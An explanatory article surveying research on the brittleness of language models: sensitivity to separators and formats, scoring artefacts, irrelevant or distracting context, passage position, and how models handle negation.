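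The paper proposes adding a line that names the separator to the top of the prompt. This raised average accuracy in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. Qwen's average on MMLU rose from 49.7% to 63.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's average on CommonsenseQA rose from 29.9% to 57.8%. The paper describes these gains as greater robustness, but the gap between the best and worst separator, a measure of brittleness, grew in four of the nine combinations. For Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA, it grew from 29 points to 46.

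Su and colleagues also recommend the line break and the exclamation mark as separators. Both gave GPT-4o a below-average score on MMLU, which fits the earlier finding that good formats don't carry over from one model to another.

### The order of examples and options

Attention draws only on earlier tokens, so swapping two solved examples in a prompt changes the vectors for both examples and everything the model computes after them. Lu and colleagues showed in 2022 that reordering the examples could by itself change accuracy greatly, and that the best order for one model was often not the best for another. Bertsch and colleagues found in 2024 that models that can read very long prompts became much less sensitive to order when given hundreds of examples.

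Reordering the answer options can also change a model's answer, because it changes the letter that the model must produce. If "paracetamol" moves from B to A in a medical question about ulcers, a model with a slight preference for one letter can change its answer even though its knowledge of ulcers is the same.

### Markdown, tables and prose

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, compared Markdown, plain text, prose and tables on five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It tested format together with the number of instructions, and then together with the length of the context.

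In the instruction test, each model had to write a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules. A program could check every rule, such as a word count, a fixed closing sentence or a forbidden word. The table shows the share of essays that broke no rule, averaged over formats.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
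| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

No format prevented this collapse. A model that obeyed each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently, would follow all 80 in an essay less than 2% of the time (0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 0.017), so a score near zero doesn't mean that the models ignored the rules.

The share of individual rules obeyed is a better measure of the effect of format, which was usually small. The share differed by less than 2.5 points between Markdown and plain text for both Claude models and Qwen 27B, at every number of rules. Qwen 35B did better with plain text, by 4.8 points at 160 rules. The effect was larger for Gemini, whose share at 80 rules was 10.7 points lower with prose than with plain text, and 15.0 points lower with a table than with plain text. Many of Gemini's bad outputs contained no essay, only a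 fragment of what looked like the model's private check of the rules.

The position of the rules mattered about as much as their format. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's compliance by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini's by 8.7.

For the context test, Eliav generated facts about 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures, so that no model could know the answers from training. The prompts ran from about 2,000 tokens to about 512,000. Up to the 64,000-token level, every model recalled nearly every fact in every format. At the 128,000-token level, Claude Haiku recalled 38% of the facts from plain text and 82% to 87% from the other three formats. Plain text was the shortest version, at about 94,000 tokens compared with 128,000 for the table, so length cannot explain its lower recall.

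Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse pattern at the longest level, recalling 87% from plain text, 82% from tables and 67% from either Markdown or prose. Three-quarters of its failures with Markdown were replies that it had too little information, so part of the gap comes from how often the model declined to answer.

Each of these figures comes from 20 questions asked three times, so one question is worth five points. Formats that score within a few points of each other therefore can't be ranked, but a gap of 48 points is too large to come from a question or two. Eliav never varied the number of rules and the length of the context in the same test, so the study doesn't show how their effects combine.

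### The form that the answer must take

A prompt can also specify the format of the output. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, calls such a specification a wrapper and tested five: the bare answer, a JSON object, labelled lines, labelled lines between a begin marker and an end marker, and some reasoning followed by a final answer line. Four models answered 200 questions from each of seven benchmarks five times with each wrapper, producing 140,000 outputs.

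The index is a spread, calculated for each model and task:

$$\mathrm{FSI}(m,t)=\max_f A_{m,t,f}-\min_f A_{m,t,f}$$

Here A is the accuracy of model m on task t with wrapper f. Mehta defines a second index, the Parseability Sensitivity Index (PSI), in the same way, but replaces accuracy with the share of outputs in which the scoring program could find an answer.

| Model | Average FSI | Average PSI |
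|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.763 | 0.969 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.024 | 0.003 |

With the JSON wrapper, 85.3% of Phi-4's outputs began with a code fence, the row of backticks that chatbots put around computer code, even though the prompt forbade Markdown. The scoring program found an answer in 2.8% of the outputs, and accuracy was 0.7%. Random guessing would score far higher on these benchmarks, so the result is almost no evidence of whether Phi-4 could answer the questions.

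Mehta then compared accuracy with parseability across all 140 combinations of model, task and wrapper, controlling for average differences between models, tasks and wrappers. When parseability was 10 points higher, accuracy was about 8 points higher. Part of this link is true by definition, because the program counts an unreadable answer as wrong. Still, it shows that most of the variation came from whether the program could read the output.

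The experiment probably exaggerates the problem. Mehta cut off every output after 24 tokens, even when the model was supposed to reason before answering, so a model that reasoned for two sentences would never have reached its answer. The one stable model was by far the largest, but four models are too few to show whether size matters.

Some output instructions cause failures that no scoring program can repair. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) describes models that had to write their answer as `\boxed{ANSWER}` and sometimes copied the placeholder "ANSWER" instead of replacing it. Reading the first box instead of the last changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, because a model that copied the placeholder almost never wrote another box.

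### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that some reported brittleness may come from scoring programs that mark right answers wrong. They object to two common scoring methods. One searches the output for an answer in a fixed pattern, which fails if the model phrases its answer differently. The other, log-likelihood scoring, ignores what the model would have written and checks which of the permitted answers has the highest probability.

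The second method, which compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first token, can make an error that is easy to miss. One of Hua and colleagues' prompts asks the model to reply "I have chosen option" and then the letter. A model that follows this instruction gives "I" a high probability as its first token, so the method ranks four tokens that are all unlikely to come first.

The researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and had another language model judge whether each response matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2-9B's accuracy across templates was 28 points with log-likelihood scoring but only half a point with the judge. Using the judge also made the ranking of the four open models more consistent across templates, raising the average correlation between rankings from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means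 an identical order. On a maths benchmark whose standard scoring program already recognises equivalent expressions, the program and the judge gave almost the same result. People who checked 3,600 of the answers mostly agreed with the judge.

The older evidence fits this objection well. Sclar and colleagues mainly used log-likelihood scoring, and when they switched to matching the start of the output, the median spread rose from 7.5 points to between 12 and 28, depending on the model. In the Falcon models, accuracy under this matching had a correlation of at least 0.93 with the share of valid answers, so a bad layout lowered accuracy mostly by stopping the models from giving any permitted answer.

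In two of the paper's tables, which layout looks better depends on the scoring method. In a task about classifying stereotypes, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83% under log-likelihood scoring but lowered it from 61% to 33% under matching. This makes it hard to attribute the difference to the model alone.

The single-character study is open to the same doubt. Su and colleagues scored their open models by log-likelihood, and Llama-3.1-8B got between 42% and 48% on ARC-Challenge. The same model got 83% on that benchmark with Hua and colleagues' judge. The prompts differed too, but such a large difference suggests that the scoring missed many answers the model could have given. For GPT-4o, Su and colleagues had to write their own answer filter after the standard one failed. They report only accuracy, which counts answers the filter couldn't read as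 wrong, so the 45.6-point gap is not a reliable measure of lost knowledge.

*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) separated scoring errors from the real decline in the model's performance. When Llama 3.3 70B was given five solved examples, the original scoring program failed to read 76% of its outputs, and a corrected program failed on 2%. The reading failures lowered the model's F1 score, a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1, by about 0.53. The model's real decline was about half as large, at 0.27, but still considerable.

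The scoring method is a less likely explanation for Eliav's results. Gemini's outputs left out essays, which a human reader would also have found missing. In the recall test, Claude Haiku had to supply a single name or number whatever the format of the source text, so there is no obvious reason why the scoring method would lower the result for plain text by 48 points.

*Flaw or Artifact?* itself also contains evidence against the objection. People judged the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Hua and colleagues stress that 73% of the questions got the same verdict every time, but the verdict on the other 27% changed between right and wrong at least once. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, 48% changed. The software always took the most likely token, so deliberate random sampling did not cause the changes, although disagreement among the human judges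 may explain some of them on the open-ended questions.

Results for Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge show how both findings can be true. Accuracy varied by only half a point between templates because gains and losses cancelled out, yet the answers to 14% of the sampled questions switched between correct and incorrect under at least one template. The objection therefore explains away many dramatic swings in benchmark scores, and rankings based on them, but two people who lay out the same question differently can still get different answers.

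### When a program reads the answer

If a model answers a question about painkillers with "paracetamol" inside a code fence, a person can still use the answer, but a program that expects bare JSON will return an error. Hua and colleagues would remove such failures from the score. For a developer building a medical service on a language model, however, they are product failures, so a judge that ignores them measures the wrong thing.

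Such failures are rare in many current models and very common in some small ones. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often pattern matching failed on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The rate never exceeded 3.6% for the largest Gemma 3 model, but it reached 47.4% on one benchmark for a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Some newer and larger models also fail. In *ScopeBench* (2026), four of 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced at least one unreadable answer across four structured tasks.

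A program can also read the wrong part of an answer without producing an error message to alert the developer. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) describes a program that took the last number in each response as the model's rating. Grok 4.3 sometimes gave its rating before explaining it, so the program recorded a number from the explanation in 25 of 2,400 trials. In 14 of those trials, the number was within the permitted range, so a range check could not have caught the error. A program that used the same method to extract the dose from "500 mg, at most four times in 24 hours" would record 24 instead of 500.

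Developers can write programs that strip code fences and accept several phrasings. Some providers offer modes that restrict the model to valid JSON while it writes. Mehta recommends them where the format is strict, but his experiment did not test them.

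## How irrelevant text around a question changes the answer

Models often receive more text than they need to answer a question. A chat includes earlier questions, and a search step can add irrelevant pages.

### A test with meaningless words

Zhang and colleagues wanted text that could neither inform nor mislead a model, so they invented words. A program generated strings of three to eight random letters and discarded any that are common in English. It then built ten blocks of about 10,000 tokens each from a list of 10,000 of these words. One block starts "nwz grfogdm qzdk cfkywa".

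The questions came from four benchmarks: 500 each from MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects), Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions), and 190 from GPQA (hard science questions). Eight models answered every question 20 times on its own and 20 times with a block of pseudo-words in front, using each block twice.

Let $s_{i0}$ be a model's chance of answering question i correctly on its own, and $s_{ij}$ its chance after block j. The change for that question, averaged over M blocks, is

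$$\Delta_i=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}s_{ij}-s_{i0}$$

A negative value means that the extra text did harm. Instability (INS) is the average size of the change over all N questions, ignoring its direction. Worst-tail degradation (WTD) is the average loss over the K% of questions with the worst changes, which is m questions. Zhang and colleagues set K to 10.

$$\mathrm{INS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i| \qquad\qquad \mathrm{WTD}_K=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\Delta_{(\ell)}$$

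Suppose a test has four questions. Without the pseudo-words, the model gets the first right 8 times in 20 and the second 16 times in 20. With them, those two figures swap, and the results for the other two questions stay the same. The changes are +0.4, −0.4, 0 and 0, so the mean change is 0 and accuracy looks stable. But the absolute changes add up to 0.8, so INS is 0.2 (0.8 divided by 4), and accuracy on the worst quarter of the test, a single question, falls by 0.4.

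INS does not capture instability when one block helps a question and another harms it. The formula averages over the ten blocks before dropping the sign, so the two effects cancel.

### Steady averages, unstable answers

The table shows results on GPQA, where both measures were highest. Accuracy is the score without extra text, and INS and WTD are shown with the noise floor subtracted.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean change | INS | WTD |
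|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | −0.8 | 6.2% | 21.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.3% | −0.9 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.0% | −0.2 | 3.0% | 7.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 54.5% | +0.6 | 6.6% | 22.7% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3% | 53.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.4% | −2.1 | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6% | 21.5% |

GPT-5.5's average moved by no more than 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks. Mistral-Large-3's average on GPQA fell by only 3 points, but its chance of answering correctly fell by 53 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. A few averages changed more. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA, although the pseudo-words contained no scientific information, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA.

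Results on most questions hardly changed. The tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that worsened most together accounted for 88.3% of the total change. In one example, GPT-5.4 correctly named Liverpool as the runner-up in a Champions League group, but named Napoli when the prompt included the pseudo-words. Nearly all the new errors on SimpleQA were factual errors like this one, while about 62% of those on MMLU-Pro were calculation errors.

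Irrelevant text affected different questions in different models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, where 1 would mean that the same questions rose and fell together. Noise can hide a correlation, so Zhang and colleagues also split each model's trials into two halves and compared them. The two halves had an average correlation of 0.73, so each model's changes were largely repeatable but not shared with other models. A developer therefore can't use one model's list of fragile questions to protect another model.

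Answers tended to change somewhat more on questions where the model was already uncertain (a correlation of 0.21 between uncertainty and the squared change), but its uncertainty barely predicted whether the change would help or harm.

### What the noise correction can rule out

Chance accounts for about half of the uncorrected scores for GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro. The INS was 4.6% with a noise floor of 2.2%, and the WTD was 20.6% with a floor of 10.6%. For Mistral-Large-3 on GPQA, the uncorrected WTD was 65.3% and the floor was 12.1%, so random sampling cannot explain most of that loss.

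The correction is approximate and probably subtracts too much. Noise inflates the measured size of a change most when the true change is zero, but the method subtracts the full noise floor even from questions with a real change. INS can never be smaller than the size of the mean change, so gpt-oss-120b's corrected INS of 1.2, with a mean change of −2.1, is a sign of over-subtraction.

The researchers also estimated WTD by using half the trials to pick the worst-hit questions and the other half to measure their loss. This gave a higher figure in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, including 61.7% for Mistral-Large-3 on GPQA. The WTD figures in the table are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

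Neither method shows which feature of the extra text affects the answers. Adding pseudo-words also made the prompt longer and put an additional message before the question, and the main experiment doesn't separate these effects. Twenty trials per condition are also too few to establish whether the answers to any one question really changed.

In the main results, the models also had little or no chance to reason. Zhang and colleagues switched reasoning off where they could and used the lowest setting for the other two models, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The reasoning setting affects ability. GPT-5.5 scored 80.2% on MMLU-Pro without reasoning and 89.2% with low reasoning.

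### Type of text, length and training

GPT-5.4 also showed instability when more natural text replaced the pseudo-words: random tokens, random web pages or 20 earlier turns of unrelated questions and answers. The earlier turns produced the highest INS on both benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, possibly because they look most like the task itself. Pseudo-words had the highest WTD on MMLU-Pro but the lowest on SimpleQA, so no type of text was the most harmful across both measures and both benchmarks.

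Even ten tokens of pseudo-words had a measurable effect. GPT-5.4's WTD kept rising as the text grew from 10 tokens to 10,000, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. Length also changed which questions were affected. For GPT-5.4, the changes after 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those after 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those after 10,000. Testing with short text therefore can't identify the questions that a long document will affect.

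Training can make a model both more accurate and less stable. Zhang and colleagues tested open models on MMLU, an older exam benchmark, with 1,000 tokens of text placed before each question. They read the probability of the correct option directly from each model, so their results contain no sampling noise.

| Model | Accuracy before and after final training | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.5% → 73.8% | 3.7% → 6.3% | 13.7% → 21.3% |
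| Gemma 4 12B | 58.5% → 78.5% | 6.7% → 8.4% | 24.5% → 40.7% |

In OLMo-3-7B, whose developers publish copies of the model from every training stage, instability first appeared during the initial training on large amounts of text. It rose again when the model learned from example answers, although accuracy changed little at that point. Learning from example answers is part of final training, the stages that turn a plain text predictor into an assistant.

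### Reasoning helps, but extra text can cut it short

Letting a model reason before it answers reduces instability. When Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low on MMLU-Pro, INS and WTD both fell sharply. Raising it from medium to high did not lower WTD further. At high effort, calculation errors had mostly disappeared, but the model still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

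GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode, improved when prompted to think step by step. Its WTD fell from 19.7% to 6.4% on MMLU-Pro, but only from 11.8% to 7.6% on SimpleQA. Working through a problem can catch an arithmetic mistake, but it helps less with recalling a fact, such as who finished second in a football group.

Extra text can also weaken this protection. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put passages of Shakespeare before 400 olympiad maths problems and before the GPQA questions. The table shows accuracy without and with Shakespeare, and how much the added text shortened the models' reasoning.

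| Model | Olympiad accuracy | Reasoning length | GPQA accuracy | Reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% → 67.8% | −43% | 85.1% → 82.1% | −44% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% → 67.0% | −32% | 84.1% → 82.6% | −44% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% → 64.0% | −51% | 78.3% → 57.6% | −66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% → 80.3% | −14% | 89.6% → 89.6% | −16% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% → 70.8% | −21% | 81.6% → 78.0% | −31% |

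Differences of two or three points could be chance, but gpt-oss-120b's loss of 21 points on GPQA is far too large for that. Shorter reasoning did not always lower accuracy. The largest reduction in reasoning length, 74%, was for Gemini 3 Flash when it answered GPQA questions after one unrelated question in the same chat, and its score fell by only 0.9 points. In a closer analysis of 30 olympiad problems, the losses were mainly on the medium and hard ones.

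Irrelevant text in the prompt shortened the model's reasoning mostly by reducing how much it checked its answer. In Qwen3-32B, the reasoning before the first candidate answer shrank by 12%, and the reasoning after it shrank by 36%. To find the cause, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning, cut off the last 64 tokens and let the model continue with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt. Without any Shakespeare, the model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases. With 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare, it did so in 46% of cases and wrote "wait" and "but" about half as often. The reasoning up to the cut was the same, so the extra text itself made the model stop sooner.

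A prompt demanding maximum effort made gpt-oss-120b write 14% more on the olympiad problems both with and without the Shakespeare text, so adding the text still halved the length of its reasoning. Extra training on examples with irrelevant text kept a small OLMo model's reasoning close to its usual length, but such text still lowered its accuracy.

On GPQA, gpt-oss-120b lost 2 points with pseudo-words and 21 with Shakespeare. The two studies used different text and prompts, and the model also reasoned for different lengths. Zhang and colleagues ran it at its lowest reasoning setting, while in the Shakespeare study it normally wrote about 10,800 tokens of reasoning per question, so the added text could cut much more. Question difficulty probably matters too, since on MMLU-Pro at high effort, pseudo-words shortened the same model's reasoning by a fifth but lowered its accuracy by only 0.4 points.

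### Sentences that look relevant

Research on distracting text in language models began with irrelevant details that a careless reader might use in an answer. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence at a time to 100 school maths problems. In one problem, Jeanne needs tickets for three fairground rides, and the added sentence gives the distance her neighbour rides to the bus station every day. OpenAI's Codex model, working step by step, solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved every altered version of only 6% of the problems.

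The topic of the irrelevant sentence mattered most. Accuracy was 63.1% when the sentence fitted the story and 80.7% when it was about something else, such as a shoe size. Sentences with a name from the problem also lowered accuracy more than sentences with a new name. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised overall accuracy to 77.8%, and taking the majority answer from 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%.

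The 23-point drop probably overstates the harm from irrelevant text. Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their methods had already solved, and Codex got only five of the originals wrong. Even harmless edits that changed answers at random would have lowered the score, because Codex had many right answers to lose and hardly any wrong ones to correct. The comparison between topics doesn't have this weakness, since both kinds of sentence were added to the same problems.

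*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) added irrelevant clauses that are easier to mistake for part of the problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Clauses of this kind lowered the score of every model in the study, by more than 65% for Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause did not fix this for most of them.

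Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models match patterns from their training data and do not truly reason. The results fit that view, but they also fit a milder explanation, that models trained on thousands of school maths problems, which rarely include irrelevant numbers, may have learned to treat every number as relevant. The kiwi error would then come from a wrong assumption about the question, which leaves open how well the model reasons once it has the right facts. Codex's improvement when told to ignore irrelevant details gives this explanation some support.

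All these models are now old, so the 65% figure doesn't show how today's best models would do. The weakness still appeared in later research, though. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used artificial maths problems that controlled exactly how many distractions appeared and where. The distractions affected both the steps that models chose and their arithmetic within those steps. Training on problems with strong distractions improved accuracy, even on kinds of problem that weren't in the training.

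An irrelevant sentence that looks relevant and a block of pseudo-words cause different failures. The kiwi clause contains a number that fits into the sum, so the wrong answer can be traced to it, and most models make the same mistake. Pseudo-words contain nothing a model could use in its answer. They help on some questions and harm on others, and which ones depends on the model. The small average changes of 2026 therefore don't prove that models have overcome the problem of 2023, because the newer test used a much weaker kind of distraction.

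Related text can also pull an answer towards its own topic or wording. *The Illusion of Robustness* cites earlier work on "contextual entrainment", the tendency of models to give higher probability to tokens that have already appeared in the prompt, whether or not they are relevant. This effect can be useful. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B's top choices for continuing "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football", but they shifted to words such as "Spanish" when the prompt began with a sentence about Russians speaking Russian. Unrelated sentences and random tokens slightly lowered the score of the correct word in most of the models.

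In the painkiller question, the sentence about the museum's opening hours doesn't point to either drug. A sentence saying that the patient's brother takes ibuprofen for his knee is a harder test because it repeats the name of the wrong answer, though it is just as irrelevant to the ulcer.

### Where the needed text sits

Irrelevant text can also make a model miss the passage that contains the answer. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Accuracy was usually highest when it came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 88.3% when given only the right passage and 56.1% when given none. With 20 or 30 passages and the right one in the worst position, it scored lower than it did with no passages.

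Models have since become much better at finding a single fact in a long text. In Eliav's 2026 test, all five models recalled nearly every fact from prompts of up to about 64,000 tokens. But the position of the task itself can still matter a great deal. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed school maths problems in the middle of about 8,000 tokens of other material. A Qwen model solved 4% of them, MiMo-v2-Flash 22% and Kimi K2.5 40%.

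Adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models in the study to within 4 points (two of the 50 problems per test) of their score when the problem appeared only at the end. Evidently, the models could still do the maths but lacked a clear sign of which text to act on. A second copy in the middle helped much less reliably, raising Kimi K2.5 to 92% but leaving Qwen at 4%. At 64,000 tokens, even a copy at the end left two of the four models in a follow-up test 10 to 12 points short.

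Zhang and colleagues always put the question last, where models tend to do best. Their figures may therefore understate how unstable answers are when someone asks the question first and follows it with a long document.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for why models tend to recall information in the middle of a long input less well. Attention passes information forwards through many layers, so the earliest tokens have the most routes to the final output, while the last token has a direct one. Tokens in the middle have neither advantage, even before training starts. The paper calls this disadvantage inevitable for this kind of model, but leaves measurements on large trained models to future work. Models in 2026 have good recall, which suggests that training can overcome much of the initial disadvantage.

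A passage's position may affect answers less in real search systems than in laboratory tests. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), summarising earlier research, describes the effect as marginal in practical retrieval-augmented generation. Position weakens the influence of misleading passages as well as useful ones, which offsets some of the harm.

### Retrieved passages that miss the point

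When a search step returns the wrong pages, the harm depends on how those pages relate to the question. *MUDDLE* (2026), a benchmark that tests related and random distracting documents separately, cites earlier work in which some off-topic documents improved the answers.

*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) shows that telling a model to use only the provided text can stop it from answering when that text is irrelevant. Without any passages, a model correctly answered 83.7% of questions about well-known people and things. When given three true but off-topic passages and told to answer only from them, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, the model named the San Francisco 49ers when it had no passages, but replied "Not enough information" when the search had missed the right page.

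Unlike the flips that pseudo-words cause, this failure occurred because the model followed its instructions to answer from the passages. The two scores also come from different prompts, since the prompt without passages could not include that instruction. Still, a user would see a correct answer disappear after a search that found nothing useful. Even with the passages that the search normally returned, accuracy was about six points lower than with no passages.

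Letting the model fall back on its training would recover some of those answers, but it would also allow guesses when the search fails, which the instruction is meant to prevent.

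## How models and search engines handle the word "not"

A model fails on typos, new layouts or irrelevant text when its answer changes, but it fails on the word "not" when its answer stays the same. If someone asks which painkiller is not safe with a stomach ulcer and the model answers "paracetamol", as it would without the "not", it has warned the patient against the safe drug. A model that has learned to overlook small oddities in a prompt handles typos better, but it could easily overlook "not" too, since the word usually adds just one token.

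Kassner and Schütze showed in 2020 that language models of the time often completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". Later benchmarks covered more kinds of negation. CondaQA, from 2022, has 14,182 questions and answers about passages that together contain more than 200 different negating words and phrases.

### Models that repeat the answer

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether recent models still have this weakness. The researchers took questions from six benchmarks. PopQA and RippleEdits ask for facts, PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds require reasoning about invented people, and GQA and PTR ask about pictures. A program negated each question with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", so that "What is the capital of India?" became, for example, "What is not the capital of India?" The researchers then used GPT-5.6 Luna,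 an OpenAI model, to remove pairs in which the negated question was ungrammatical, ambiguous or differed from the original in more than the negation. Most of the removed pairs contained "never", which adds the idea of time. Of 126,756 pairs, 105,048 remained, and about half of those made up the final test.

Each model answered the two questions separately, and the researchers scored a pair only if the model had answered the ordinary question correctly. The test would otherwise be unfair, because a model that thinks Barcelona is the capital of Spain could answer "Barcelona" to both questions and be right the second time.

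| Model | Ordinary questions answered correctly | Same answer repeated after negation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2% | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% |

The averages count every benchmark equally, so SynthWorlds raises them noticeably even though it supplied only 840 of the 105,048 pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer on 65% of the SynthWorlds pairs and on 26% to 49% of the pairs from each of the other benchmarks. Without SynthWorlds, Claude Sonnet 5's average would be about 35%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's about 49%.

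GPT-5.6 Luna also judged whether two answers were the same, including when the answers were its own. People agreed with 98% of the 102 judgments they checked on Gemma 3 12B's answers, so the judging is unlikely to have distorted the figures much. Random sampling cannot explain the repetition in the open models, because they always chose the most likely token.

When a model did change its answer, the new one was the right kind of thing, such as another city or another colour, in 87% to 98% of cases. Yoon and colleagues did not check whether the new answers were true. That hardly matters for capital cities, but one prompt reads "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", and a different occupation could be another job he has held.

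### From "not" to a new answer

Yoon and colleagues studied how models change an answer in response to negation by examining the internal computation of four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, in cases where negation had worked. They used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal computation from one run into another, as in the typo experiments that restored clean attention patterns. They then measured how much the answer changed.

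The measure compares the log-probabilities of the old and new answers. Suppose the log-probability of "Madrid" is 5 higher than that of "Paris" on the ordinary question and 3 lower on the negated one, a swing of 8. A patch that narrows the gap on the negated question from 3 to 1 undoes 2 of those 8, or 25%.

The effect of "not" reaches the last token, where the model forms its answer, mostly through other words in the prompt. In layers 8 to 11, attention carries the effect to the words that name the kind of answer, such as "the capital of". Patching this route moved the balance between the answers by 15.1% of the full swing. In layers 22 to 25, the effect passes to the last token from those words and from others in the prompt. The route from those words and the route from the others each accounted for 21.9%, while the direct route from "not" to the last token accounted for 1.3%.

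Negation changes the vector at the last token in much the same way whatever the question. At layer 22, the change for a single question had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 with the mean change over all questions, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. A change this uniform can hardly contain the new answer, so the model must produce one afterwards. When the researchers subtracted the mean change, the model returned to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

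The later layers respond to the signal in several ways. Attention consists of many units, called heads, that work in parallel. Some heads normally use "Spain" to retrieve "Madrid", but after negation they use "Spain" much less. In one of these heads, the share of attention on the words that identify the answer fell from 36.3% to 8.6%. Other heads attend more to "the capital of" and raise the scores of cities in general, which keeps the answer in the right category.

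The choice of a particular city comes largely from neurons, small units that process each token's vector separately after the attention step. They tend to favour the same candidates within a category even when the original answers differ, so they might favour "Paris" for many questions about capitals. Amplifying the neurons' response made alternatives such as "Paris" slightly less likely and the original answers far less likely. The neurons therefore seem to work at least as much by making the original answer less likely as by making a new one more likely.

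When a question contains "not", Gemma weakens the original answer and strengthens a favoured one, which can be the answer the question rules out. Yoon and colleagues contrast this with classic psychological accounts, in which people first bring the original meaning to mind and then use it to decide what to exclude.

Resetting five heads to their values from the ordinary question undid 21.4% of the swing, and resetting 256 neurons undid 24.7%, compared with 2.1% and 0.1% for random sets of the same size. Resetting both undid 35.2%, so most of the swing must also depend on other parts of the model. The uniform signal is much clearer in Gemma than in the other models. Subtracting it at layer 24 raised the share of original answers from 4.6% to 41.8% in Gemma 3 12B, but only from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5-9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, subtracting it at that layer had no effect, but subtracting it at an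 earlier layer worked better.

### Why confident answers survive

The same changes occur when a model fails, but they are weaker. In the head described above, attention to the identifying words fell from 38.1% to 17.2% in failed cases, about twice the level it fell to in successful ones.

This helps to explain why, when "not" is added, models most often repeat the answers they were most confident in, a pattern that held on average across the six open models. Suppose adding "not" lowers the score of "Madrid" by 4 points relative to the next most likely answer. If "Madrid" was 2 points ahead, the model switches to the other answer, but if it was 6 points ahead, the model still answers "Madrid". People would expect the opposite, since someone who is sure of the capital should find it easy to name a city that isn't.

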